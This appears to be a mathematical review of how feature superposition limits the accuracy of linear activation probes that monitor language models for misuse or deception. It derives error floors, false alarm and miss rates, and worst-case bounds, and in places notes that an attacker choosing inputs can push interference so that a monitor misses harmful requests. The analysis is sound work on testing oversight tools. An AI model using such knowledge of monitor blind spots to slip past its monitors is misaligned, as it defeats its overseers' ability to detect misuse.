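# False positive rates of activation-based monitors under feature interference

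## Activation monitors, overlapping features and the two kinds of error

An activation monitor, or probe, is a small classifier that checks a large language model's internal state for signs of misuse or deception while the model runs. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a vector of d numbers, called its activation, where d is usually in the thousands. The monitor converts the activation into a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold chosen by the operator.

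Probes are attractive mainly because they require little extra computation. The usual alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) notes that frequent calls to a second model add cost and delay, while a probe reuses computation that the first model has already done and can score every token. Google has deployed probes for cyber misuse in its Gemini models, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. However, the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

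The way models store information may limit the accuracy of activation monitors. If a layer represents many more properties of the text than it has dimensions, the representations must overlap, and a probe for one property also responds slightly to the others. A probe for harmful text will then flag some harmless text and miss some harmful text.

### Readings, thresholds and rates

The simplest monitor is a linear probe. It multiplies the activation entry by entry with a fixed vector w of d numbers and adds up the products. This inner product is the reading, which the probe compares with the threshold. For a whole prompt, the linear probe that Kramár and colleagues use as a baseline averages the readings over all tokens. Many newer monitors are more elaborate, such as the one that Alfano and colleagues built, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, but the mathematics is clearest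 for the linear probe.

A monitor's false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it fails to flag, which equals one minus recall. Both rates need a unit, because a "case" may be a token, a conversation or a trace (the full record of an AI agent's work on a task). A false alarm rate of 1% per token is very different from a rate of 1% per conversation.

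Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate. The ROC curve plots the share of harmful cases caught against the share of harmless cases flagged at every possible threshold. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half (Gao, 2026, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*). Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

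An AUROC is not an error rate at any threshold, and it can look good when the monitor is useless. Gao tested a probe that predicts whether an agent will obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.92. At the threshold that Gao had fixed in advance for a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 test cases that contained an unsafe attempt. (A case here was a group of ten attempts at the same task.)

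### The additive model

A feature is a property of the input, such as "mentions a password", that the model represents as a direction in the space of activations. The standard mathematical picture comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. With a noise term added, it is

h = x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + … + xₘaₘ + z

Here h is the activation, m is the number of features, and aⱼ is a unit vector in the direction of feature j. The strength of feature j on this input is xⱼ, which is zero if the feature is absent, and z is the part of the activation that the features don't account for. The features are sparse, meaning that only k of the m strengths are non-zero on a given input, where k is far smaller than m. Sparsity is a natural assumption for language. Elhage and colleagues give the example that most tokens do not refer to Martin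 Luther King.

At most d directions can all be perpendicular to one another in d dimensions. If a network stores m features as directions and m exceeds d, some of the directions must overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap can be small, because a space of many dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are *almost* perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition. They trained a very small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network gave one dimension each to the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

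Suppose now that a monitor looks for feature 1. The obvious choice of w is the feature's own direction a₁, and engineers call such a probe a matched filter. Writing ⟨a, b⟩ for the inner product of a and b, its reading is

⟨a₁, h⟩ = x₁ + (x₂⟨a₁, a₂⟩ + … + xₘ⟨a₁, aₘ⟩) + ⟨a₁, z⟩

The first term is the signal. The bracket is interference, the part of the reading that comes from features other than the monitored one, and the last term is noise. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the reading in the same way, but its d counts features and its m counts dimensions, the reverse of the usage here. The inner product of two directions of length one is the cosine of the angle between them, so perpendicular features contribute nothing.

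Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call interference positive when another feature inflates the reading and negative when one deflates it. The two signs matter on different inputs. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, points out that all k active features interfere when the monitored feature is absent, which risks a false alarm, while the other k − 1 interfere when it is present, which risks a miss.

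### Five features in a plane

Five features in a plane make an example small enough to work through completely. Their directions are unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, so m = 5 and d = 2. Features 2 and 5 are each 72 degrees from feature 1 (cosine 0.309), and features 3 and 4 are each 144 degrees from it (cosine −0.809). Every active feature has strength 1, and there is no noise. The monitor is the matched filter for feature 1, with a threshold of 0.5, halfway between the readings of 0 and 1 that the feature would give without interference.

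If only one feature is active at a time, the monitor makes no errors. Feature 1 gives a reading of 1, its neighbours give 0.309 and the remaining two give −0.809. Errors begin when two of the five features are active together, which can happen in ten ways.

| Active pair | Reading for feature 1 | Feature 1 present? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2; 1 and 5 | 1 + 0.309 = 1.309 | yes | correct alarm |
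| 1 and 3; 1 and 4 | 1 − 0.809 = 0.191 | yes | miss |
| 2 and 5 | 0.309 + 0.309 = 0.618 | no | false alarm |
| 2 and 3; 2 and 4; 3 and 5; 4 and 5 | 0.309 − 0.809 = −0.5 | no | correct, no alarm |
| 3 and 4 | −0.809 − 0.809 = −1.618 | no | correct, no alarm |

Neither neighbour could set off the alarm alone, but the two together do. If all ten pairs are equally common, the false alarm rate is one in six (17%) and the miss rate is two in four (50%). No threshold removes both kinds of error. A threshold between −0.5 and 0.191 removes the misses but keeps the false alarm, while one between 0.618 and 1.309 removes the false alarm but keeps both misses. The AUROC is 0.92, because a pair with feature 1 gives a higher reading than a pair without it in 22 of the 24 possible comparisons.

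When Elhage and colleagues trained their network on five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, the features formed a regular pentagon. The network also learned a small negative offset that cuts off weak positive interference, roughly as a threshold does for a monitor. However, they warn that such tidy geometry is probably at least partly specific to toy models.

### What counts as an error floor

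A trained probe need not use a₁ as its vector, but in the pentagon training can help only a little. The activation for the pair 2 and 5 is 0.618a₁, which lies inside the quadrilateral whose corners are the four activations that contain feature 1. A linear reading at an inside point is a weighted average of the readings at the corners. If all four corners are above the threshold, the inside point is too, so every linear probe gets at least one of the ten pairs wrong. The matched filter with its threshold moved to 0 already achieves this minimum.

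One mistake in ten is therefore the error floor for linear probes on these inputs, meaning the error that remains however much data one uses to train a monitor of that kind. The ten pairs produce ten different points in the plane, so a nonlinear monitor that had memorised them would make no errors. But if strengths can vary, feature 1 alone at strength 0.618 produces exactly the same activation as features 2 and 5 together at full strength, and no monitor of any kind can tell the two apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, where a dark red and a salmon pink land on the same point.

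Error rates that researchers measure contain more than the floor, and the other ingredients respond to different remedies.

- **Too little data.** A small training set gives a poor w, and a small set of harmless examples gives an unreliable threshold. Gao calculates that certifying a 5% false alarm rate with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. More data shrinks this error.
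- **Wrong labels.** A probe that learns from mislabelled examples learns the mistakes, and a wrong label in the test set makes a correct verdict look like an error. Alfano and colleagues had a language model label their data by working through a fixed set of policy questions. They left a passage unlabelled unless every line of questioning that remained open led to the same answer.
- **Changed inputs.** A probe may meet text in use that differs from its training text. Kramár and colleagues found that probes they had trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones. A different training set or a different design can reduce this error.

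Gao similarly separates three problems: there may be too little data to set a threshold, no threshold may work well (the floor is a case of this), or the deployment data may not resemble the calibration data. More calibration data can solve the first problem but isn't guaranteed to solve the other two.

### The argument for a floor

The reasoning from superposition to an error floor rests on five premises.

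1. Features add linearly, as in the formula for h.
2. There are more features than dimensions, so m is larger than d.
3. Several unrelated features are active at once.
4. The monitored property is one of these features, and the monitor reads it linearly.
5. Training has not given the direction of that feature any special protection.

It follows that the monitor's reading varies with whatever else the text contains, and that no amount of training data can prevent this. This does not establish how often the reading varies enough to cross the threshold. That happens constantly in two dimensions, but in thousands of dimensions the overlaps are far smaller, and the floor on the error rate could be too low to matter.

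Each premise can also be challenged separately. Elhage and colleagues say that representing features as directions "isn't a trivial claim". The third premise fails if features occur one at a time, in which case the pentagon monitor makes no errors. It also fails, in a way that helps the monitor, if the features that overlap with the monitored one tend to occur alongside it. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", whose overlap makes each easier to detect. Unusual combinations, such as Christmas in July, cause problems.

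On the fourth premise, Garg and colleagues distinguish linear *representation*, where the features add up to the activation, from linear *access*, where an inner product can recover them. A model may have the first without the second, in which case a linear probe has a minimum error rate that a more sophisticated monitor could beat. The monitored property may also not be a single feature. "Harmful cyber request", for example, could well be a blend of many.

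The fifth premise is perhaps the easiest to overlook. A linear probe has no interference if its vector is perpendicular to every feature direction except the monitored one. No probe can meet this condition when the other m − 1 directions span the whole space, as they do in the pentagon. But if the model keeps one dimension clear for the monitored feature, the others span only the remaining d − 1 dimensions, and a probe along the clear dimension has no interference. The small networks of Elhage and colleagues kept dimensions clear for features that were important enough to the training objective. A large model might do something similar for harmfulness or deception, particularly after training to refuse harmful requests. Only experiments on trained models can settle how far each premise holds.

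### One monitor, the worst input, and all monitors at once

Theorems about superposition address at least three different questions, and writers often cite a result about one as if it settled another. For the pentagon with a threshold of 0.5 and ten equally common pairs, each question has a different answer.

The false alarm rate of a monitor in ordinary use depends most directly on how often the monitor errs on typical inputs. In the pentagon, it errs on three pairs out of ten. For k active features with random directions in d dimensions, *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical size of the interference at about √(k/d), which is 0.1 for 100 active features in 10,000 dimensions.

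On its worst input, the pentagon monitor fails, since the pair 2 and 5 always sets it off. Worst-case performance matters when somebody chooses the text on purpose, for instance an attacker who looks for combinations that hide a harmful request. A worst-case guarantee has to hold even when all the interfering features push the same way. Garg and colleagues obtain one by keeping every overlap below ε/k, where ε is the error they can tolerate, so that k overlaps together stay below ε. This requires a number of dimensions that grows with k² instead of k, and they proved that no linear scheme can do much better if it must read every feature correctly on every input with k active features.

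The chance that monitors for all m features are right at the same time can be lower than the chance that any one of them is right. If each of the five features in the pentagon has its own matched filter, all five monitors are right when the two active features are neighbours. When the active features are two places apart, their monitors miss both, and the monitor for the feature between them raises a false alarm. Each monitor is therefore right on 70% of the pairs, but all five are right together on only half.

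At realistic scale, the three questions lead to very different numbers of dimensions. Suppose there are 100,000 features with random directions, 20 of them active at full strength, with no noise and a tolerated interference of 0.5. By the bound Vompa uses, about 850 dimensions are enough to keep one monitor's interference within tolerance with 99% probability, and about 2,700 are enough for all 100,000 monitors at once on one set of active features. For a guarantee that covers every possible set of 20, the same bound combined with the ε/k condition gives about 88,000. Fewer dimensions may be enough in each case, but the figures show why a theorem that covers every possible set is poor evidence that a single monitor fails in practice. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the same gap for recovering all features at once. Their guarantees allow k to grow almost in proportion to d when the active features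 are random, but only in proportion to √d when they may be the worst possible set.

Requiring all monitors to be right "all at once" can mean either that the expected number of wrong monitors is close to zero or that usually no monitor is wrong. In the pentagon, half of the pairs produce three errors each and the other half produce none, for an average of 1.5 errors per pair. Li and colleagues show that this clustering persists at scale. They studied units that each test whether two particular features are both present, with one unit for every pair of features and the threshold at the midpoint. When k is very small compared with m, bringing the expected number of errors close to zero takes about 16k log m dimensions, while getting every output right with high probability takes half as many.

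## The error rates of one monitor on typical inputs

If feature directions are random, a matched filter's error rates on typical inputs depend almost entirely on d/k, the number of dimensions per active feature. The mean and spread of the monitor's reading are enough to derive these rates.

### The reading when directions are random

Suppose the feature directions are drawn independently and uniformly from the unit sphere. On a given input, k features are active at strength 1, and there is no noise. The monitor is the matched filter for feature 1.

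The overlap ⟨a₁, aⱼ⟩ with another direction is zero on average, since aⱼ and −aⱼ are equally likely. Its average square is exactly 1/d. If we rotate the axes so that a₁ lies along the first one, the overlap is the first coordinate of aⱼ. The squares of the d coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so that average is 1/d. A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√d in size, or 0.016 for d = 4,096.

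If feature 1 is absent, the reading is a sum of k such overlaps. Positive and negative overlaps partly cancel and their variances add, so the reading has mean 0 and standard deviation √(k/d). (An attacker who can choose the active features can prevent the cancellation.) If feature 1 is present, the reading is 1 plus k − 1 overlaps, so it has mean 1 and standard deviation √((k − 1)/d), which is nearly the same.

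A sum of many small independent terms is approximately normal. Let Q(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. For a threshold t between 0 and 1,

false alarm rate = Q(t√(d/k))

miss rate ≈ Q((1 − t)√(d/k))

Both are rates per reading, which means per token for a monitor that scores every token. With d = 4,096 and t = 0.5, the formula gives these false alarm rates:

| Active features k | Standard deviation of the reading | False alarm rate per reading |
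|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 3 in a million |
| 100 | 0.16 | 7 in 10,000 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| 400 | 0.31 | 5.5% |
| 800 | 0.44 | 13% |

The miss rates are almost identical to the false positive rates because the threshold is halfway between the two means. The largest difference is at k = 50, where one fewer interfering feature lowers the miss rate to 2.4 in a million.

The false alarm rate is very sensitive to k, the number of active features, when the rate is low. Going from 50 to 100 active features multiplies the rate by more than 200, while going from 200 to 400 multiplies it by less than 5. As a result, a few dense inputs can produce nearly all the false alarms. If 90% of inputs have 50 active features and 10% have 400, the overall false alarm rate is 0.55%. Putting the average of 85 active features into the formula would give 0.026%, about one-twentieth of the correct rate.

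### The exact law

Li and colleagues derive the exact distribution of the readings for a slightly different model, in which every coordinate of every direction is an independent normal variable with variance 1/d, so the directions have lengths close to 1 but not exactly 1. They hold the activation h fixed and consider the distribution of the feature directions given h.

The direction of an absent feature played no part in forming h and is independent of it. Its inner product with h is therefore exactly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖h‖/√d, where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The direction of an active feature is one of the k vectors that add up to h, so given h it equals h/k on average, and the mean reading is ‖h‖²/k. With H = ‖h‖²/k, the law is

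absent feature: √(kH/d) · W

active feature: H + √(kH/d) · (Z − Z̄)

Here W and Z are standard normal variables, one for each feature, and Z̄ is the average of Z over the k active features. H has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/d), which is 2.2% for d = 4,096. Replacing H by 1 and dropping Z̄ gives back the simple formulas.

The simplification has little effect on the false alarm rate of a single monitor. With d = 4,096 and t = 0.5, averaging over H raises the rate, in relative terms, by about 2% at k = 50 and 0.5% at k = 100. This discrepancy comes only from variation in the length of the monitor's own vector. If the operator rescales that vector to length 1, the reading of an absent feature in this model is exactly normal with variance k/d.

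For their units that test whether two features are both present, Li and colleagues prove that the normal tail is accurate when k is much smaller than d and d is much smaller than k². When d is large compared with k², errors are so rare that small departures from the normal curve are significant relative to the error rate. They also show that, for the same units, the leading term in the exponent of the error rate is the same for Gaussian directions as for directions with independent coordinates from any other well-behaved distribution.

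The conditional law is also useful in practice because ‖h‖ is easy to measure. If directions are random, an absent feature's reading has standard deviation ‖h‖/√d, which we can compute without knowing k or the strengths. Many language models use RMSNorm, which rescales activations to the fixed length √d. After this rescaling, an absent feature's reading has standard deviation 1 on every input, and an active feature of strength 1 has a reading of about √(d/k).

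A fixed threshold therefore behaves differently before and after rescaling. With d = 4,096 and a threshold of 3.2 on the rescaled activations, the false alarm rate is 0.07% however many features are active, but the miss rate rises from 0.07% at k = 100 to 50% at k = 400. With a threshold of 0.5 on the original activations, both rates are 5.5% at k = 400. Vompa points out that rescaling leaves the ratio of signal to interference unchanged, so it does not make the two classes easier to separate.

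### Why the number of features hardly matters

The total number of features, m, does not appear in any of these formulas because an inactive feature has strength zero and adds nothing to the reading.

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. For threshold units that each read a fixed number of features, the average share of wrong outputs goes to zero exactly when d/k goes to infinity, with no condition on m. One of their examples has about a trillion features, 1,024 of them active, in about 273,000 dimensions. With a unit for every pair of features, at least one unit was wrong on 85% of simulated inputs, but the expected share of wrong units was 7 × 10⁻²². The logarithm of m in many theorems about superposition comes from requiring all the monitors to be right at once.

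The derivation above averaged over random directions, but a trained model has one fixed set. Each monitor therefore has its own list of m − 1 overlaps, and each input picks out k of them. For random features, the mean square of this list tends to get closer to 1/d as m grows. With 100,000 features, it typically differs from 1/d by less than half a percent, so nearly every monitor has an error rate close to the formula. The random-input guarantee of Ivanitskiy and colleagues also covers a fixed set of directions, provided that the directions are spread almost evenly and no two overlap much.

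m does matter when it is not much larger than d, because a linear probe can then do clearly better than the matched filter. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, consider linear monitors for all m features, each scaled to give a reading of 1 for its own feature at strength 1. The mean squared interference from one other feature, averaged over all pairs, is at least

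(m − d)/(d(m − 1))

The bound tends to 1/d, the value for the matched filter, as m grows. The best vector for feature 1 is proportional to Σ⁻¹a₁, where Σ is the sum of the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ over all features. It puts less weight on parts of the space where many directions cluster. For seven sets of random directions, with m between 4.5 and 85 times d, the best vectors came within 0.05% of the bound.

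For random directions, the best linear probe has about 1 − d/m times the interference variance of the matched filter. With d = 4,096, k = 100 and t = 0.5, the matched filter's false alarm rate is 690 per million. The best linear probe lowers it to 3 per million if m = 2d, 370 per million if m = 10d, and 650 per million if m = 100d.

Shi and colleagues give a much larger improvement, a factor of m/d, for the squared error in estimating the strengths of the features, but it doesn't carry over to monitors. When the directions are spread perfectly evenly, the improved reading is the matched filter's reading multiplied by d/m. This reduces the squared error because most features are absent and should read zero, but it shrinks signal and interference by the same factor. A monitor whose threshold is also multiplied by d/m therefore makes exactly the same mistakes as before.

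### Unequal strengths, weak targets and noise

Active features in a real model do not all have strength 1. Feature j contributes xⱼ⟨a₁, aⱼ⟩ to the reading, with variance xⱼ²/d. The variance of the interference is then L²/d, where L is the length of the vector of the other strengths, so that L² is the sum of their squares. If the monitored feature has strength x₁ when present, the mean readings of the two classes differ by x₁. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the separation:

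D = x₁√d / L

For k unit-strength features, D is √(d/k), which is 6.4 for 100 features in 4,096 dimensions.

The variance of the interference depends on the squares of the feature strengths, so a few strong features can dominate it. One feature of strength 10 contributes as much variance as 100 features of strength 1. Adding it to the 100-feature example raises the false alarm rate from 0.07% to 1.2%, assuming the strong feature is active on a random subset of inputs. If it is active on every input, it shifts every reading by the same amount, and the operator can cancel the shift by moving the threshold.

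The miss rate rises sharply when the target is only weakly active. In the same example, with the threshold at 0.5, a monitor misses 5.5% of cases in which the target has strength 0.75, 50% of those with strength 0.5 and 95% of those with strength 0.25. A lower threshold catches more of them but causes more false alarms. With the threshold at 0.25, the monitor misses 5.5% of targets with strength 0.5 and raises a false alarm on 5.5% of inputs where the target is inactive. Halving the strength of the target has the same effect on D as quadrupling the number of active features.

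Noise also adds to the variance. Li and colleagues prove that independent Gaussian content with a mean squared length of v² affects a reading as much as v² additional active features would. This "noise" may be meaningful information that the model uses for other purposes. If an analyst has identified only a quarter of the active features, the interference variance is four times what the analyst would calculate. With 100 identified features in 4,096 dimensions, the false alarm rate would be 5.5% instead of the calculated 0.07%.

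### Vompa's guarantee and simulations

Vompa proves a bound that needs no normal approximation. If s other features are active, with strengths of at most 1, the probability that their interference exceeds ε in either direction is at most

2 exp(−dε²/(2s))

Only upward interference causes false alarms, so the false alarm rate at a threshold of ε is at most half of this. For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.5, the bound is 0.6% with 100 active features and 36 in a million with 50. Both figures are roughly ten times the Gaussian estimates because the bound has to hold for any number of features and any strengths up to 1.

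Vompa's main theorem covers all m readings at once, with noise. It divides the tolerance ε into a share α for noise and a share 1 − α for interference. For any set of at most k active features chosen independently of the directions, every reading is within ε of the true strength, except with probability δ₁ + δ₂, if

d ≥ 2k ln(2m/δ₁) / ((1 − α)²ε²)

and the noise in each coordinate is below a limit proportional to αε/√ln(2m/δ₂). The proof leaves the constant in the noise limit unspecified, so only the first condition yields numbers. With 4,096 dimensions, 100,000 features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure from interference, it allows 30 active features if there is no noise. If half the tolerance is set aside for noise, it allows only 7. By the Gaussian formula, a single monitor with a threshold of 0.5 could have 189 active features before its false alarm rate reached 1%.

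The proof gives noise and interference fixed shares of the tolerance, but in use only the sum of the two has to stay within it. Because they are independent, their variances add. When there is little interference, the reading can tolerate more noise, and vice versa, which Vompa calls "budget borrowing". With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.16. Adding noise with the same standard deviation to the reading would double the variance and raise the false alarm rate from 0.07% to 1.2%, as would another 100 active features.

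Vompa also tested the Gaussian approximation by simulation, with 40,000 trials for every combination of settings. The settings covered 2 to 24 active features, 512 to 4,096 features in total, 64 to 512 dimensions and tolerances from 0.1 to 0.9. A trial failed if any feature's reading was off by more than the tolerance. Vompa compared predicted and observed failure rates only for settings with at least 100 failures, to limit sampling error to about 10%.

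The observed rates approached the Gaussian prediction as failures became rare. The prediction adds up the features' separate failure probabilities, so it is too high when failures are common and several features often fail in the same trial. With only two active features, the prediction also counts their mutual overlap twice.

These simulations test rarer errors in a single reading than the number of trials suggests. One hundred failures in 40,000 trials is a failure rate of 0.25%, but with 4,096 features each trial checks about 4,096 readings, so the chance of an error in any one reading is about 6 in 10 million. That is below the lowest rate in the table above. However, the main tests used random directions, as the theory assumes, and Vompa describes the connection to real language models as speculative.

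### Trading false alarms against misses

Measuring the reading in standard deviations reduces the whole trade-off to one number. Harmless readings then have mean 0, harmful readings have mean D, and both have standard deviation 1. If the threshold is at z, the false alarm rate is Q(z). A miss occurs when a harmful reading, which is normal around D, falls below z. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Then

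miss rate = Φ(z − D) at a false alarm rate of Q(z)

With 400 active features in 4,096 dimensions, D is 3.2. A false alarm rate of 1% corresponds to z = 2.33 and a miss rate of 19%. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% raises z to 3.09 and the miss rate to 46%.

The AUROC also depends only on D. The difference between a random harmful reading and a random harmless one is normal with mean D and standard deviation √2, and the AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, Φ(D/√2). Solving for D gives

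D = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A false alarm rate and a miss rate measured at the same threshold also determine D, which equals Φ⁻¹(1 − false alarm rate) + Φ⁻¹(1 − miss rate).

A measured D then implies an effective number of interfering features, K. This is the number of unit-strength active features with random directions that would produce the same separation for a unit-strength target. Since D would then be √(d/K),

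K = d/D²

| AUROC | D | K for d = 4,096 | Miss rate at 1% false alarms | Miss rate at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 1,250 | 70% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 760 | 50% | 78% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 380 | 17% | 42% |
| 0.999 | 4.37 | 210 | 2% | 10% |

Under these assumptions, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 misses half of the harmful cases at a false alarm rate of 1%.

The conversion assumes that both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, but real readings can be far from this. Gao's probe had an AUROC of 0.92, for which the formula would predict a miss rate of 37% at 5% false alarms, yet it missed every unsafe case. One way to check the assumptions is to calculate D at several thresholds, which should give the same value apart from sampling error. If D shrinks as the threshold rises, the AUROC overstates the monitor's performance at low false alarm rates.

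### Interpreting the effective number

K is most informative when it is much larger than the plausible number of active features. Suppose a monitor has an AUROC of 0.99 in 4,096 dimensions, so that K is about 380, but other evidence suggests that only about 50 features are active. Random interference from 50 features of equal strength would misrank fewer than one pair in ten billion, so almost all of the monitor's errors must have another cause.

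A large K can have several causes, and K alone is not enough to distinguish them. With unequal strengths and noise, K equals (L² + v²)/x₁², so a few strong features or a weak target can make it large. A poorly aligned probe can too. If the cosine between the probe's vector and the feature's direction is c, the misalignment multiplies the signal by c but leaves the interference about the same, so K becomes k/c². With a cosine of 0.5, 50 active features give a K of 200. Wrong labels also lower the measured D and raise K.

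The estimate of K also depends on the choice of d. If all the feature directions lie within 500 of the 4,096 dimensions, 50 active features give a D of √(500/50), or about 3.2. An analyst who calculated K from that D using d = 4,096 would get about 410 instead of 50.

A value of K close to a plausible number of active features is only weak evidence of random interference, since any of these causes could produce the same value. K can also be far below the true number of active features if the model keeps a dimension clear for the monitored feature, or if the features that overlap with it are rarely active on the test inputs. Shi and colleagues note that features which seldom occur together can point in opposite directions with little interference. K therefore reflects the interference on a particular set of test inputs, and a harder set of harmless examples could give a much larger value for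 the same monitor and model.

K also does not limit nonlinear monitors. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares linear probes with sparse decoding, which searches for a small set of active features that together explain the whole activation. With 10,000 features, the linear probes scored below 0.1 on a measure of how well they recovered the true features, where 1 is perfect. Sparse decoding with the true feature directions scored at least 0.83 at every size tested. However, a decoder needs good estimates of these directions, and the paper identifies learning them as the main obstacle.

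## Coherence and the overlap that cannot be avoided

The error rates for typical inputs are based on the assumption that feature directions are random. A model's features might overlap less than random ones, and an attacker might choose highly atypical inputs. In both cases the largest overlap between any two features matters, and no arrangement of features can reduce it below a certain value.

### The Welch bound

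The coherence μ of a dictionary (the full set of feature directions) is the largest absolute inner product between two different directions:

μ = max |⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩| over all i ≠ j

It is 0 if all the directions are perpendicular and 1 if two of them are identical or opposite. If m is larger than d, the Welch bound limits how small it can be:

μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1)))

The proof uses the m × m matrix of all inner products ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩. Since the directions have only d coordinates, this matrix has rank at most d, so at most d of its eigenvalues are non-zero. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues add up to m, and their squares must add up to at least m²/d. The squared eigenvalues have the same sum as the squares of all the entries in the matrix, and the diagonal contributes m to that sum. The squared overlaps therefore add up to at least m²/d − m. Dividing by the m(m − 1) off-diagonal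 entries gives an average squared overlap of at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). The largest squared overlap is at least the average, and taking the square root gives the bound.

A dictionary meets the bound exactly when the d eigenvalues are equal and the overlaps all have the same absolute size. Equal eigenvalues make the dictionary a tight frame, which means its directions are spread so evenly that the squared inner products with any unit vector add up to m/d. Overlaps of equal absolute size make it equiangular. For example, three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, form an equiangular tight frame. Their overlaps are all −0.5, which in absolute size equals the bound of 0.5 for m = 3 and d = 2.

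The pentagon is a tight frame, as Shi and colleagues note, but it isn't equiangular. Its average squared overlap of 3/8 is the smallest possible, yet its coherence is 0.809, well above the Welch bound of 0.612. No arrangement of five features in a plane has a lower coherence, because among five lines through a point in a plane, two are always 36 degrees apart or less, and the cosine of 36 degrees is 0.809.

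Equiangular tight frames exist only for special combinations of m and d. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use a classical result that 1/μ must be an odd integer in such a frame if m is larger than d + 1 and not equal to 2d. For one million features in 4,096 dimensions, 1/μ would have to be 64.13, so no such frame exists. A dictionary can still come very close to the Welch bound. Because 4,096 is a power of 4, there is a known way to construct 2,049 sets of 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions in which any two directions from different sets have an overlap of exactly 1/64 in absolute value. Together the sets contain 8.4 million directions, and a million of them have a coherence of 0.01563, compared with a Welch bound of 0.01559.

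### Interference from the worst combination

If k features are active with strengths of at most 1, interference changes a matched filter's reading by at most kμ. The reading is therefore at most kμ when the monitored feature is absent and at least 1 − (k − 1)μ when it is present at full strength. The monitor raises an alarm only for readings above its threshold, so a threshold of 0.5 gives no errors as long as kμ is at most 0.5. In the near-optimal dictionary, this guarantee covers up to 32 active features.

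Random directions are much worse by this measure. One million directions form 500 billion pairs, whose overlaps have a standard deviation of 1/64. Among that many pairs, the largest overlap is about seven standard deviations from zero, or 0.11. The usual estimate √(4 ln m/d), which follows from a bound that Garg and colleagues use, is slightly higher at 0.12. With either value, the guarantee covers only 4 active features.

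| One million features, d = 4,096 | Near-optimal dictionary | Random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.016 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Active features that kμ allows at threshold 0.5 | 32 | 4 |
| Interference from the worst 50 features | 0.78 | 3.2 for a typical monitor |
| Standard deviation of interference from 50 random features | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The last two rows show that the worst case is a poor guide to ordinary use. Fifty features chosen to interfere the most would add 3.2 to a typical monitor's reading in the random dictionary, while fifty chosen at random cause a false alarm in about 3 readings per million. The near-optimal dictionary has almost the same average squared overlap as the random one, so it has almost no advantage on random inputs. It helps against an adversary, or against unlucky combinations of features that recur in real text.

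For a single monitor in a random dictionary, kμ is also too pessimistic, because it is calculated as if all k interfering features overlapped with the monitored one as much as the worst pair among all 500 billion. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact criterion for inputs with at most k active features, all at strength 1. Some threshold separates every input that contains the monitored feature from every input that doesn't if and only if the absolute values of the feature's k largest positive overlaps and k − 1 largest negative overlaps add up to less than 1. For a typical feature in the random dictionary, the sum is about 0.92 for k = 7 and 1.06 for k = 8, so such a threshold exists when up to 7 features can be active, but not when up to 8 can.

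### Every input compared with random inputs

Ivanitskiy and colleagues study when the matched filters for all m features, each with a suitable threshold, are correct at the same time. They prove guarantees that hold for every possible set of k active features, and separate guarantees for randomly chosen sets.

The paper finds that, for every possible set of features, k can grow no faster than in proportion to √d. In an equiangular tight frame with more than d + 1 features, the exact limit on k is ⌊⌈1/μ⌉/2⌋. If such a frame existed for 1/μ = 64.13, the limit would be 32, the same as the kμ argument gives. The kμ argument is exact here because every overlap has the maximum size and at least one feature has enough overlaps of each sign to make both a false alarm and a miss possible. For normally distributed directions, the paper proves that the limit is between order √(d/log m) and order √d.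 With one million features in 4,096 dimensions, the explicit constants only place it between 2 and 215, with at least 90% probability.

For random inputs, each feature is active independently with probability k/m, so that k is the average number of active features. Each threshold is set at 0.5 plus the average interference. For a tight frame, all the monitors are right with probability at least 1 − ε if

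k ≤ d · (1/(8 ln(2m/ε)) − μ/6)

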